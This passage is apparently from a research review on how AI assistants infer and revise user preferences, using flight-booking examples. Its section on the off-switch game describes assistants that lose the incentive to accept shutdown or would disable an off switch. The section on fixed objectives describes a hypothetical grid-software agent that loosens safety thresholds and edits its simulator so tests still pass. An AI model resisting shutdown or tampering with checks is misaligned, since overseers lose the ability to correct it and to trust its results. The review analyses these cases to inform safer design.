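Without the second term, the assistant would ask the question with the most uncertain answer, which may not help it learn the user's preferences. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. The answer is very hard to predict but gives the assistant no information about films. MAPLE had a related problem because it ranked pairs of routes by how hard the user's choice was to predict, which favoured pairs so evenly matched that the user couldn't choose between them. In the route-planning task, the simulated user could answer about 64% of all possible questions, but only 43% of the ones this ranking put first. When a language model screened the top questions for difficulty, using the user's earlier comments, the share rose to 58%.

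*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) applied information gain to shopping. In each of 150 tasks, a user simulated by GPT-4 wanted one of ten similar products, and the assistant could ask only yes-or-no questions. At each step, a language model proposed eight questions and judged which answer to each question fitted each product. The program then picked the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about which product the user wanted. This assistant did better after three questions than the same language model did after four when it chose the questions itself.

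Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit, so even the best questions can't always find the product in three questions. The method comes close to this limit by choosing questions that divide the remaining products roughly in half. It also treats every answer as reliable, so if the user mistakenly says "no" to a feature their product has, the program rules that product out permanently. The flight calculation avoids this problem by allowing for a 10% error.

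*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) counts toward a question's value how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about preferences the assistant hasn't asked about. For example, someone who would pay $100 to avoid a stop may also pay for a better departure time, so a question about stops can inform both. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead let users edit the strongest inferences their system draws from each choice. These are easy to check, but the system may already have been sure of them, in which case confirming them adds little.

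### When a question is worth the interruption

Information gain can be used to rank questions, but not to decide whether any of them should be asked. Learning about a user's preferred departure times is useless if every flight on the next trip leaves in the afternoon. CLIPR handles this with a fixed limit of ten questions at the start. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how much an answer would improve the decision with the burden of asking the user.

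Let b(θ) be the assistant's probability for hypothesis θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if θ is true. Acting now is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

If the user gives answer y to question q, the probabilities become b_y and the best action is worth V(b_y). The value of the question is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b), with the sum over the possible answers y.

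The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds c, a fixed penalty for each question. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose the user's next trip offers a $170 flight at 06:00 and a $420 flight at 10:00. Under the price-limit hypothesis, the user would pay up to $100 to avoid the early start, so the 06:00 flight is better by $150. Under the cut-off hypothesis, suppose the user would pay up to $300 to avoid leaving before 06:30, so the 10:00 flight is better by $50. At even odds, the expected loss is $25 from booking the 06:00 flight and $75 from booking the 10:00, so without asking, the assistant should book the 06:00. If it asks first and follows the answer, it will book the wrong flight one time in ten. Its expected loss is then $15 under the price-limit hypothesis and $5 under the cut-off hypothesis, which averages $10. Asking reduces the expected loss by $15, so the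 assistant should ask unless the user would pay more than $15 to avoid the interruption.

If only afternoon flights are available for the next trip, the same flight is best under both hypotheses, so the question is worth $0 for that trip. It would still yield 0.53 bits of information, which could help on later trips. Dong and colleagues' rule, as stated, counts only the benefit to the current task, so an assistant that expects to make many more bookings for the same person should ask somewhat more often than the rule implies.

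They tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping. The flight task extended the one from Qiu and colleagues to eight features and let the assistant ask questions before its final recommendation. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Although the researchers tuned these for each task and question penalty, the new rule matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. It also adapted to the reward for a correct answer. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and with the same penalty per question, the assistant kept asking about illnesses for several rounds after the confidence threshold would have stopped it.

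The rule did worst when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the game that mixed animals and illnesses, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.38 with a penalty of 0.10 per question, while the best alternative scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it selects a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Poor estimates probably caused the losses. The language model supplied both the probabilities and the updates after each imagined answer, and its confidence in its diagnoses was poorly calibrated. A model that updates too far, as the larger ones did in BayesBench, will overestimate how much the next answer will help.

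The researchers also chose the value of the cost c. Real users may not mind a first question but may resent a fourth, and some won't reply at all. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for users who don't reply by including the probability of a response in the information gain. If half of all users would ignore the question about the 06:00 flight, it would yield about 0.27 bits on average, so an easier question that yields 0.4 bits and that nearly everyone answers would be better.

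## From a list of preferences to a decision, and the contrast with a fixed reward function

Suppose an assistant has three statements about a user, ranked from most to least accurate on past bookings: "avoids early departures", "prefers nonstop flights" and "prefers the cheaper flight". For the next trip, the options are a $150 nonstop flight at 06:00 and a $230 flight with one stop at 10:00. A majority vote picks the 06:00 flight, since two of the three statements favour it. A rule that follows the most accurate statement picks the 10:00 flight. A language model that reads all three could pick either. The decision therefore depends on how the assistant combines the statements, as well as on the list itself.

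*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* separates three roles. The discoverer, or inferring model, proposes the statements. The annotator applies each statement to a pair of options, producing the votes used earlier to measure coverage and accuracy. The executor then makes the decision. A single language model can fill all three roles, which makes it hard to tell how much the list contributes to a good prediction.

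### Comparing executors

The researchers tested five executors on comparisons of AI responses, using three datasets and six language models. One executor was a language model judge that read the whole list and both responses, then chose a response. The others used only the annotator's votes. Majority vote counted them, and priority vote followed the applicable statement with the highest accuracy. A decision tree learned branching questions about the votes, and a program called LightGBM combined many small trees.

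The table gives average results on held-out comparisons, before and after ICAI+ filtered and rewrote the statements.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
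| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

After refinement, the judge was only 0.9 points more accurate than majority vote, well within the margin of error. The two still disagreed on more than a fifth of the comparisons, so switching executors would change that many decisions while hardly changing the average accuracy. Since exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, their accuracy figures imply that the judge was right in about 57% of the disputed cases with the original statements and about 52% with the refined ones.

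The judge's accuracy fell only from 66.4% on the training comparisons to 64.5% on held-out ones, while majority vote's fell from 69.5% to 60.7%. Part of the reason is that the greedy selection described earlier favoured lists that suited majority vote in training. A judge can also ignore a bad statement or use a criterion that isn't on the list, and *Open Problems* concludes that some of the judge's accuracy comes from its own preferences.

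A user who deletes "prefers nonstop flights" from the list may still get nonstop flights, because the model predicts that most people want them. One way to check for this is to run the executor with an empty list. In the Inverse Constitutional AI experiments, a model given no principles predicted most of each user's choices.

Decision trees did worst because they have to be very large to reproduce a majority vote. Suppose 31 statements all apply. The tree can't stop until it has found 16 votes for the same option, because the remaining votes could still reverse the result. To cover the possible combinations of votes, it needs at least 2^((31−1)/2) = 32,768 endpoints. A tree that reproduces a priority order needs only 63, because it goes down the list and stops at the first statement that applies. Small trees therefore tend to turn into priority orders. With refined statements, the decision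 trees made the same prediction as priority vote 95.5% of the time.

In a booking assistant, every vote-based executor gives "prefers the cheaper flight" the same vote whether the difference is $5 or $250. A language model can weigh the prices, but its reasons for a decision are harder to check. Putting the trade-off into the statement helps with both problems. "Avoids early departures unless they save more than $100" leaves less for the executor to decide, which is probably also why ICAI+'s exceptions brought the executors closer together. Where two executors still disagree, the list doesn't settle the case, and the assistant can ask the user.

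### When models read the same statement differently

The votes also depend on which model is the annotator. The researchers took ten statements from each of the six models and had all six models apply them. When two models agreed that an original statement was relevant, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. For refined statements the figure was 73.0%, so refinement made almost no difference to agreement. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original statements, but its tables show that this is the figure for the refined ones.)

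Much of this disagreement is noise. When the same model applied the same statement twice, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average. The other five agreed 75% of the time on the original statements. The pair that agreed most often, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, did so 79.9% of the time, about as often as a typical model agreed with itself.

Broad rules are harder to apply consistently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models judged whether AI responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For two rules, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more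 than 85% of cases. This is a strict test, because one dissenting model is enough to count as disagreement, and few travel preferences are as vague as these rules.

He and colleagues then told all five models to interpret the rules in the same way, for example by sticking closely to the wording or by considering the purpose. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, though the instructions that worked best varied from rule to rule. The preference "avoids early departures" can also be read in more than one way. It may cover only the time on the ticket, or it may mean that the user wants to avoid getting up early, in which case an 08:00 flight from an airport two hours away also counts.

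Hyk and Saisubramanian got a more encouraging result for CLIPR when they gave each model the rules that other models had learned from the same user. Many rules still worked, and some models did better with another model's rules than with their own, although results varied with the task and the pair of models. This is compatible with the disagreement in *Open Problems*. CLIPR's rules came from a user's direct answers and were often very specific, such as "always serve drinks cold". The researchers also measured the accuracy of final decisions, and two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes.

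Models also write different lists from the same evidence. On PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of AI responses, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote statements about empathy and relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's were more about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. A judge predicted 65.7% of held-out choices using DeepSeek's statements and 66.0% using GPT-4o-mini's. An assistant should therefore replay some past choices with the existing list before switching to a new model, and not assume that the old model's list was the only reasonable one.

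### Written preferences and raw examples

An assistant could also skip the statements and show the executor the user's past choices. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared the two approaches and a combination of them on PREDICT's writing tasks. The table shows ratings of the assistant's writing on the same −2 to +2 scale as before.

| What the executor received | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
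| Nothing about the user | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| Inferred preferences | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| The user's past texts | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Both | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 |

As with PROSE, the examples conveyed format better and the written preferences conveyed tone better. Using both scored 17.9 points higher on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier than using the written preferences alone, and 13.1 points higher than using the examples alone.

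Legal scholarship offers a reason for keeping both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles for AI are too vague to settle how they should be applied, and that people should supplement them with decisions about particular cases. Adding rules for interpreting the principles doesn't fully solve the problem, because those rules need interpreting too.

For a flight assistant, past bookings can show the trade-offs that a short statement leaves out. Choices 2 and 4, for instance, show roughly how much the user will pay to avoid an early start. The executor uses the statement to identify which feature of those bookings to look at. The assistant can keep the whole record and retrieve only the few bookings closest to the current decision.

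### The contrast with a fixed reward function

A preference set that an assistant infers and revises differs from a fixed reward function in several ways.

| | Fixed reward function | Revisable preference set |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Defines success | Gives the best current guess about what the user wants |
| Effect of a new choice | None | Can lead to a revision |
| Outcomes it scores | All of them | Only those to which a statement applies |
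| Uncertainty | None | Possible, if the assistant keeps several sets with probabilities |
| Who can correct it | Usually engineers | The user |
| Unforeseen situations | The same formula applies | The executor has to interpret the statements |

Using words instead of numbers doesn't guarantee any of these differences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI assistants, people compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a reward model that predicts which one people will prefer. At this stage, the reward model is also a guess based on choices, and new comparisons can correct it. The engineers then train the assistant to score highly on the reward model. Unless they collect more comparisons and refit it, this training rewards responses that exploit its errors.

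A preference set can become fixed in the same way. Suppose an assistant infers "prefers the cheaper flight", never revises it, and searches hundreds of websites for the flight that satisfies it best. The statement then acts as a proxy reward written in English, and the assistant may well choose a flight with a 30-hour layover because it is the cheapest.

Numerical rewards can also be open to revision. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, describes an early and naive plan for AI alignment, which was to infer a reward function from a large database of human behaviour and then train an AI to maximise it. Researchers proposed assistance games partly in response to this plan's problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes such a game as one where the assistant and the user act in the same environment and share a reward function, but the assistant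 starts out uncertain what that function is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also allows the user's preferences to change from one round to the next, while the assistant sees only what the user does. CLIPR expresses the user's preferences in words, but its method assumes that they stay the same.

A preference set leaves some options unscored. These gaps could prompt the assistant to ask a question, but only if its executor can return no choice. Most executors choose anyway, which hides the gaps. A language-model judge picks an option whether or not any statement applies. The majority vote in *Open Problems* broke ties by picking the first response, and a booking assistant that did this would choose whichever flight was listed first.

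A user who can read a preference set may still be unable to correct it, because changing a sentence has an effect only if the executor follows the change. Some reward functions are also readable, such as the short programs that GRACE writes, and a programmer could correct one directly.

Written preferences have a clearer advantage in unforeseen situations. A reward function with no term for overnight flights treats them like any others, while a language model can infer that someone who avoids early departures may not enjoy landing at four in the morning. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this generalisation with 30 participants. After a short conversation about kitchen preferences, CLIPR's rules led to the right decision in 84.0% of familiar situations and 87.3% of unfamiliar ones, which included new objects and tasks outside the kitchen. GATE, which works from the transcript, scored 69.5% and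 85.3%. The rules had no clear advantage over the transcript in unfamiliar situations, so the good results there probably came mostly from the language model's ability to interpret what people tell it.

### Why uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to defer

An assistant that treats its preference set as a guess has a reason to let the user overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this reason with a simple model. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's incentive to propose and wait is

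Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. If the human always makes the right decision, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

Suppose an assistant finds a nonrefundable flight. It estimates a 70% chance that the booking would be worth $100 to the user and a 30% chance that it would cost them $150. Booking at once is worth 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $150 = $25 on average. If the assistant waits for approval and the user always decides correctly, the bad booking never happens, so waiting is worth 0.7 × $100 = $70. The incentive to wait is $70 − $25 = $45. The next table shows how this incentive shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. The last column shows how often the user must decide correctly for waiting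 to be at least as good as booking at once.

| Probability that the booking is good | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting for a user who is always right | How often the user must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $25 | $70 | 61% |
| 90% | $75 | $90 | 86% |
| 99% | $97.50 | $99 | 98.5% |
| 100% | $100 | $100 | 100% |

In the last row, waiting gains nothing even if the user never makes a mistake, and any chance of a mistake makes waiting worse than booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. An assistant that keeps a single preference set with no probabilities is in the same position. It may still ask for approval because its designer told it to, but its estimate of the user's preferences gives it no reason to.

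The argument also requires the assistant to treat the user's decision as evidence. If it models a cancelled booking as a random interruption, like a power cut, waiting can never be better than both booking and giving up. Uncertainty helps only if the assistant can still learn more, because otherwise it acts on its average estimate.

A robot should sometimes defer less to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot would keep deferring but would be too inefficient to be useful. But the robot does need some uncertainty when the human sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that without it, the robot will disable its off switch.

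The greater danger is an assistant that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. A flight assistant could make a similar mistake by giving a false preference a probability of 99%. This is a real possibility because language models can be overconfident about what people want.

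More evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. An assistant that expects to learn the user's preferences by watching may prefer to keep watching and acting instead of being switched off. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Defenders of the approach reply that if its initial hypotheses included the true preferences, it would by then know what the user wants, and deferring would no longer matter much. But this is hard to guarantee, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. If the assistant starts with a wrong assumption about how the user decides, more bookings could make it more confident in the wrong preferences.

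Deference may therefore need a basis other than uncertainty. Carey suggests making shutdown depend on a weaker assumption, such as one small, verified module working correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward can't meet a standard set of conditions for accepting correction and shutdown in every environment it considers. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task. In a booking assistant, "ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket" could likewise be a rule that takes priority over the preference set. If it were one statement in a majority vote, "prefers the cheaper flight" and "prefers nonstop flights" could outvote it.

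### How much a fixed objective would need to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines what happens when a very capable agent maximises a fixed objective that scores outcomes. The analysis covers both hand-written reward functions and reward models fitted to people's choices. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens their safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get such changes accepted.

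The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy reward r̂ must contain about the true reward r* if the agent is to perform safely:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

V† is the lowest performance that counts as safe. V̄ is the average performance of an agent that maximises the best objective anyone could choose without knowing what people want, and σ̄ is the spread around that average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve if it tried. When p is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because any one of them will probably be out of reach.

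For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits of information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so a reward model that learned only from such choices would need at least about 4 million choices.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. In its basic form, knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. The researchers also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number would still be enormous in practice. But people's preferences have far more structure than that, and a language model has learned much of it from text, so it wouldn't have to infer everything from a user's choices.

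An agent with limited capabilities is also much less dangerous. The paper proves that even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than acting on no information, provided that the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Engineers can limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping the agent's behaviour close to that of an earlier model. An assistant that picks from 20 listed flights is similarly limited, since the worst it can do is book the worst flight on the list. A flawed preference can do much more harm if the assistant can also open credit accounts, cancel meetings and negotiate with hotels.

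Whether the theorem applies also depends on the executor's objective. The theorem covers objectives that score outcomes, which the paper contrasts with objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. An executor that predicts which flight the user would pick is closer to imitation, while one that searches for the itinerary that best satisfies the preference set is optimising a proxy.

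As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest that an agent keep updating by receiving feedback as it acts, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning what people want from its surroundings. An agent with a revisable preference set can do all of this, but the researchers leave open when it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Much depends on whether a correction arrives in time. If an assistant books a refundable flight at 06:00, the user can cancel it and the assistant can revise its preference set. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the assistant can still learn from the complaint, but the user has already lost the money.

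## Testing whether the inferred preferences are the user's own

An assistant can often predict a user's choices from a list of preferences that would fit almost anyone. Most travellers take the cheaper of two similar flights, so an assistant that writes "prefers the cheaper flight" will often be right without having learned anything about this traveller. Researchers use three kinds of test to check whether a list describes a particular person. They can give a simulated user a known profile and see whether the method recovers it, use the inferred preferences to predict choices the method hasn't seen, or ask the person whether the statements are right.

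| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of a planted profile | The method can find preferences of that kind | Whether real people have such preferences and act on them in the same way |
| Prediction of held-out choices | The set helps to anticipate what the person does | Whether the choices were habits or mistakes, and whether the same set would fit anyone |
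| Endorsement by the user | The person accepts the description | Whether the person acts on it |

### Recovering a planted profile

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER, their method for learning from edits, on a benchmark called PRELUDE, which counts the edits made by a user simulated by GPT-4. The simulated user first judges whether the assistant's draft satisfies the user's hidden preference, and edits only if it doesn't. The researchers added the judging step because GPT-4 always changed something when they just told it to edit, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. PRELUDE also checks whether the inferred preference is closer in wording to the true one than to the user's preferences for other kinds of document.

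Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found several faults in this design. A vague description can get a full score if it's slightly closer to the right preference than to the others. A draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences may pass the first step as easily as one that meets them all, so the assistant has no reason to improve. Some of the planted preferences, such as "clear", describe how a language model writes anyway. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five profiles for summaries, so a method can do fairly well without telling the profiles apart.

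They also tested whether more accurate preferences led to fewer edits. They gave assistants every subset of the true preferences, from none to all, and had each assistant do its task five times. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.43 with PRELUDE's own measure of preference accuracy, and −0.39 with a language model's rating of how similar the preferences were to the true ones. A good benchmark should produce a much stronger negative correlation.

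PLUME, which replaces PRELUDE, is the writing test from the PREDICT and PROSE experiments, in which the user and the assistant write separately. Every preference profile has the same number of components, which should neither overlap nor describe a model's default style. Component matching rates how clearly a text shows each true preference, and its correlation with the rated similarity of the inferred and true preferences was 0.73. Squaring this correlation shows that about 53% of the variation in writing scores is associated with preference quality, compared with 18% for PRELUDE's original pair of measures.

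Component matching explains only part of this result. On PRELUDE it reached 0.42, about as strong as edit distance, so the new profiles and procedure probably mattered a great deal. Both measures behind the 0.73 are also ratings by language models, which may agree partly because the models interpret phrases such as "be sharply critical" in the same way. The check also doesn't show how well the scores detect false preferences, because the assistants in it had only correct ones.

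Even on PLUME, a more accurate description doesn't always produce better writing. Averaged over four models, CIPHER's descriptions scored 1.44 for similarity to the true preferences, and those of a stripped-down PROSE scored 1.34. But writing based on CIPHER's descriptions scored only 0.14 on the scale from −2 to +2, while writing based on the stripped-down PROSE's scored 0.74. A researcher who compared only the descriptions would have picked the method that produced worse writing. The full version of PROSE was still far from recovering the whole profile, with a similarity score of 1.49 compared with 3.87 for the true preferences.

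PLUME's unusual profiles make it easy to see whether a method has learned anything, but they are less realistic, since most people's preferences are fairly ordinary and a real assistant has to notice the few that aren't. PLUME also identifies the user and topic for the assistant, whereas a booking assistant has to work out whether a trip is for work or pleasure.

### When one model plays several parts

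In the main experiments on PREDICT, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used GPT-4o both to play the user and to infer the user's preferences. Two copies of a model share many associations, so if GPT-4o tends to express an "inquisitive" style by opening with a question, another copy will probably recognise that opening as inquisitive. A person who likes inquisitive writing might show that preference differently, and the method might then fail to infer it.

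The experiments on PROSE used four inferring models, but GPT-4o always played the user. Written descriptions did about as well as raw examples when GPT-4o was also the inferring model, and much worse on average with the other three. GPT-4o was the most capable of the four, which may fully explain the difference, but it was also the only one inferring the preferences of a copy of itself.

Using a judge related to the models being tested adds another possible bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judging model favours models trained on text that it or a related model generated. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge had generated the training text, 8.9% when another model in its series had, and 2.8% when a model from the same family but a different series had. Judging preference inference is a different task, so these percentages may not carry over, but they are a reason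 to choose a judge unrelated to the models being tested.

*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested six OpenAI models on preferences that users had only implied, with three copies of GPT-5-Chat judging the open-ended answers. GPT-5 models were right 40% to 55% of the time. Using several copies of one judge doesn't remove a bias they share, but the results correlated strongly with those from the benchmark's multiple-choice version, which is reassuring because that version doesn't need a judge. The models did worse on preferences that went against stereotypes, which suggests they were partly guessing from what people in general want.

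As an independent check, sixteen participants compared texts written for PLUME's simulated users. They favoured PROSE combined with examples over CIPHER 91.8% of the time, and over examples alone 69.4% of the time. These results agree with the automatic scores, but the texts were written for the simulated users' planted preferences, so the comparison couldn't show whether the method would have correctly inferred the participants' own.

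### How simulated users differ from people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment with people and with simulations of them. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier, and each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant using that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the people did. But they predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own repeated judgements did, raised different topics, and were more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for deciding which method works better on average, but a personal assistant has to infer one individual's preferences correctly.

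Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The people had been told what to want, and customers with their own preferences might be even harder to imitate.

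In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. A five-point gain from a new inference method could therefore be smaller than the effect of changing the simulator. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

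Hyk and Saisubramanian's tests of CLIPR, which learns rules by questioning the user, allow a rough comparison between simulated users and people on the same kitchen decisions. On familiar situations, CLIPR was right 94.6% of the time with simulated users and 84.0% with people. GATE fell from 100% to 69.5%, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. Part of GATE's drop may come from having fewer questions, since it could ask simulated users 15 but people only five. But the simulated user's preferences were also unusually easy to learn, because its prompt listed everything the user wanted and told the model not to invent anything else.

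Real conversations also lead to more mistaken inferences than synthetic ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract lasting facts and preferences from both kinds of conversation. Annotators judged an additional 22% of them problematic when the conversations were real. The most common fault, in 53.9% of the doubtful cases, was generalising from too little evidence, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. In another 16.1%, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. A flight assistant would make this mistake if it helped a user book a 06:00 flight for a colleague and then recorded that the user likes early flights.

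The annotators were strangers reading excerpts, and they agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the attributes they doubted may have been true. Many of the errors seem fixable. In a small trial with 250 attributes, a checker trained on human judgements flagged the unsupported ones, and the extracting model revised them. This raised the share of attributes that people accepted from 58% to above 90%.

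Language models also rated the later stages of personalisation more highly than people did. In 54.6% of cases, people judged a personalised response no better than a generic one, while models acting as judges widely preferred the personalised version. A benchmark with only automatic judges could therefore show progress that users wouldn't notice.

### Prediction and endorsement in the same people

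Held-out choices avoid many of these problems because they come from the person. The model's accuracy in predicting them still needs to be compared with a baseline. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the model was right most of the time without knowing anything about the participant, and seeing the participant's earlier choices raised its accuracy by only nine points.

Kirk and colleagues found that this individual part can be small. People clearly preferred a model trained on their own past ratings to one with a description of them in its prompt, but it was only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's ratings together. Without the pooled model for comparison, most of the gain would have looked like an effect of personalisation.

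Wojtowicz and colleagues measured both prediction and endorsement in their two experiments on named preference dimensions, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. They preregistered both experiments, specifying their hypotheses and tests in advance. After five practice rounds, participants chose which response to a dilemma was more ethical or understandable, or which film they would rather watch right now.

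The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group only made choices. The other two also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One of these groups corrected the inferences by keeping or removing each one, and the other used the five-level scale.

To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted a model to 19 of a person's 20 choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each choice. For the choices-only group, they compared the named dimensions with the same number of random directions. For the other groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the person's corrections. Participants in the two correction groups also compared summaries from the two models. Everyone rated one prediction from each model, usually for pairs of options where the models disagreed.

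| Group | People | Gain in accuracy (points) | Preference for the new summary | Higher rating for the new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | Not tested | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five-level scale | 151 | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | Not tested | +2.17 |
| Films, keep or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
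| Films, five-level scale | 146 | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Positive values in the last two columns favour the model with named dimensions or corrections, and all of them are statistically reliable. Among people who kept or removed inferences about films, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which is too small a drop to show that their corrections did harm. Yet these people preferred the corrected summary more strongly than either group that made corrections on dilemmas did, although the dilemma corrections improved accuracy.

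The split is wider for the models that participants saw. The accuracy gains in the table come from models that the researchers refitted after the experiment with better settings, which gave people's corrections less weight. With the original settings, the gain on films was 0.1 points for the keep-or-remove group and 0.5 for the scale group, neither distinguishable from zero. So on films, both kinds of correction made the summaries more appealing without reliably making the displayed model more accurate. People may have found the summaries more appealing simply because they recognised their own edits.

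Corrections were most useful when the model had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without corrections converged. An assistant might therefore get more from showing its inferences to a new user than to someone whose last fifty bookings it has already seen.

These experiments give another reason to be cautious about results from simulated users. Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the procedure with artificial participants who cared about two or three dimensions and usually corrected the model accurately. With the original settings, corrections on the five-level scale added 5.7 points on dilemmas for the artificial participants but only 1.1 for real people. The gain for real people was not statistically significant.

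Hyk and Saisubramanian also asked for endorsement in their kitchen study with 30 people. They tested the methods in random order on 14 familiar and 41 unfamiliar situations. CIPHER, the third method, was less accurate than CLIPR and GATE, at 61.4% in familiar situations and 80.5% in unfamiliar ones. Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating than the other two.

Twenty-nine of the 30 participants agreed or strongly agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. Yet the rules led to the wrong decision in about one in six familiar situations, and accuracy varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. Some participants must therefore have approved of rules that often led to the wrong decision for them.

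The participants were all aged 18 to 30, so the study is weak evidence about older people, who may have more settled habits or stricter diets. The researchers used a fixed preference profile across the three methods so that changes of mind wouldn't affect the comparison. The paper doesn't specify whether each participant had their own profile or everyone shared one. If they shared one, the accuracy figures measure how well the methods recovered an assigned profile, and only the 96.7% figure concerns the participants' own preferences.

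### When endorsement and prediction disagree

The result on films may have arisen because people misjudge themselves. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people's reports of what mattered to them matched their choices less well for films than for homes. Another possible reason is that a general statement can be true of someone without describing what they want tonight. The experiment asked what people would rather watch "right now", and a person who loves serious dramas can still pick a comedy after a long day.

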